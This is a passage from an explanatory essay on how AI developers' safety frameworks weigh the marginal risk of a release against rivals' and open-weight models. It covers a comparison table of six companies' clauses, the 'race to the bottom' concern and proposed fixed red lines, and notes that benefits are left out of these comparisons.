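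This is the recklessness that *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns of. Companies' forecasts can also reinforce one another. If company A publishes because it expects company B to, and B publishes because it expects A to, both forecasts come true, though perhaps neither company would have published without them.

This reasoning is most tempting when a disaster is already likely. The LessWrong post compares AI developers with laboratories that do risky virus research, and imagines one whose poor security gives it a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. If ten other labs were just as careless, this lab would still add about 0.9 percentage points to the monthly risk, nearly as much as if it were the only one. So other labs' carelessness is hardly an excuse when the risks are small and independent.

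If a company counts rivals' future models when it estimates the harm of a release, it must also count them when it estimates the benefit, and it will then find little benefit to anyone but itself. The company could avoid most of these problems by counting a rival's model only after the weights are public.

### How current rules use comparable models

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) studied the safety frameworks in which AI companies explain how they handle dangerous capabilities. Thirteen organisations had published one by October 2025, and at least six of them referred, directly or indirectly, to risk relative to competitors' models. Companies often revise these frameworks, and Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026.

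| Company and version | How the framework uses other models | What it says about benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Anthropic may lower its safeguards if a rival reaches, or is about to reach, a dangerous capability without equivalent ones | Nothing in this clause |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones | Nothing in this clause |
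| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | It may protect a model less if public models with weaker security are about as capable | It may also do so if the benefits of open release outweigh the risks |
| Meta, February 2025 | A model counts as critical only if a disaster would not happen without it | Meta weighs benefits for models below that level |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Microsoft considers what a model adds to existing tools, including open-weight models | Nothing in this clause |
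| Amazon, February 2025 | Amazon considers what a model adds to public research and existing tools | Nothing in this clause |

OpenAI's clause has the most conditions. The company must rigorously confirm that the rival's model is dangerous and judge that lowering its own safeguards wouldn't meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's and share evidence that they are. These conditions stop OpenAI from becoming the least careful company, but the least careful company still determines how far everyone else may lower their safeguards. Williams and colleagues call this a "race to the bottom" and note that it could happen suddenly, rather than gradually as in the boiling frog comparison.

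They also doubt that companies can judge one another's models well. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it was still unsure whether its own model had crossed the relevant threshold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that companies also define danger levels differently, so the same model might be over one company's threshold and under another's. Comparisons with open models are easier because anyone can download and test them. But for a fair comparison, a developer still has to fine-tune the older models as thoroughly as its own, which OpenAI didn't do for gpt-oss.

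Even an accurate comparison may not show that the total risk stays the same. Williams and colleagues list other conditions that would have to hold, such as misusers knowing about the rival's model and being able to switch to it easily. A fraudster who has never heard of GLM may well know OpenAI, so a release by a famous company can add risk even if an equally capable model is already out.

The number of accidents, such as a model giving someone dangerous medical advice, depends on how many people use a risky model. Williams and colleagues therefore expect accidents to increase when another company lowers its safeguards. But people who switch from a nearly equal open model face about the same risk as before, so most of the added accidents would happen to people who had used a closed service or no AI at all.

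Meta's definition has a different weakness. If two equally capable models have been released, a terrorist who could use one could also use the other. Withholding just one of them would not prevent the disaster, so neither counts as critical. Williams and colleagues compare this reasoning to a case about asbestos. A worker spends time in five mines, and exposure in any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner can say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but courts in some places would still hold all of them liable. If Meta's test applied to benefits, neither of two equally good models would get credit for the time it saves a hospital, because the hospital could have used the other.

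The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which helps companies comply with the EU's AI law, also refers to comparable models. Williams and colleagues read it as letting a company compare its model with open ones when deciding how well to protect it from theft. This makes sense because a thief gains little by stealing a model when an equally good one is free to download. Williams and colleagues find it less clear whether the code allows the same comparison for safeguards against misuse and accidents.

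Tse and colleagues propose rules specifically for open models, with requirements that depend on how a model compares with the closed frontier. A model that exceeds the frontier would need the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring after release. One that matches it would need standard tests, and one well below it would need only simplified tests and self-regulation.

This baseline moves even when nobody publishes an open model. A model that matches the best closed ones today may be well behind them in a year, so a developer who waits could face lighter checks for the same model. Lighter checks may be justified if defenders have used the better closed models to fix weaknesses in the meantime, but not for dangers like biological weapons, where defences take years to build.

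Tse and colleagues would limit this problem by setting fixed red lines for harms such as cyberattacks and biological threats. A developer would have to suspend the release of any model that crosses one, however far the model is behind the closed frontier. They also want developers to review the red lines periodically as open models improve. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight models, found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when to release advanced ones. It proposes basing each model's openness on a rigorous assessment of its risks, which would also make a developer's case for release depend less on what its rivals have published.

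None of these rules requires developers to recalculate the benefits of a release when they recalculate its risks. Google DeepMind's framework mentions the benefits of open release without saying what to compare them with. Tse and colleagues come closest, but their method of comparison covers only risk. The OECD's *AI Openness* (2025), a primer for policymakers, does treat marginal benefits and marginal risks as parts of a single assessment.

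Leaving benefits out of the comparison matters most when companies react to one another. Williams and colleagues note that Meta may accept weaker safeguards because it also considers a model's benefits, and that other companies could then cite Meta's model to justify weakening their own safeguards. Meta's model might be worth its risks because it is the first of its kind. A company that later releases a near copy can cite Meta's model as evidence that the copy adds little risk, and the clauses in the table don't require the company to show that the copy adds any benefit.
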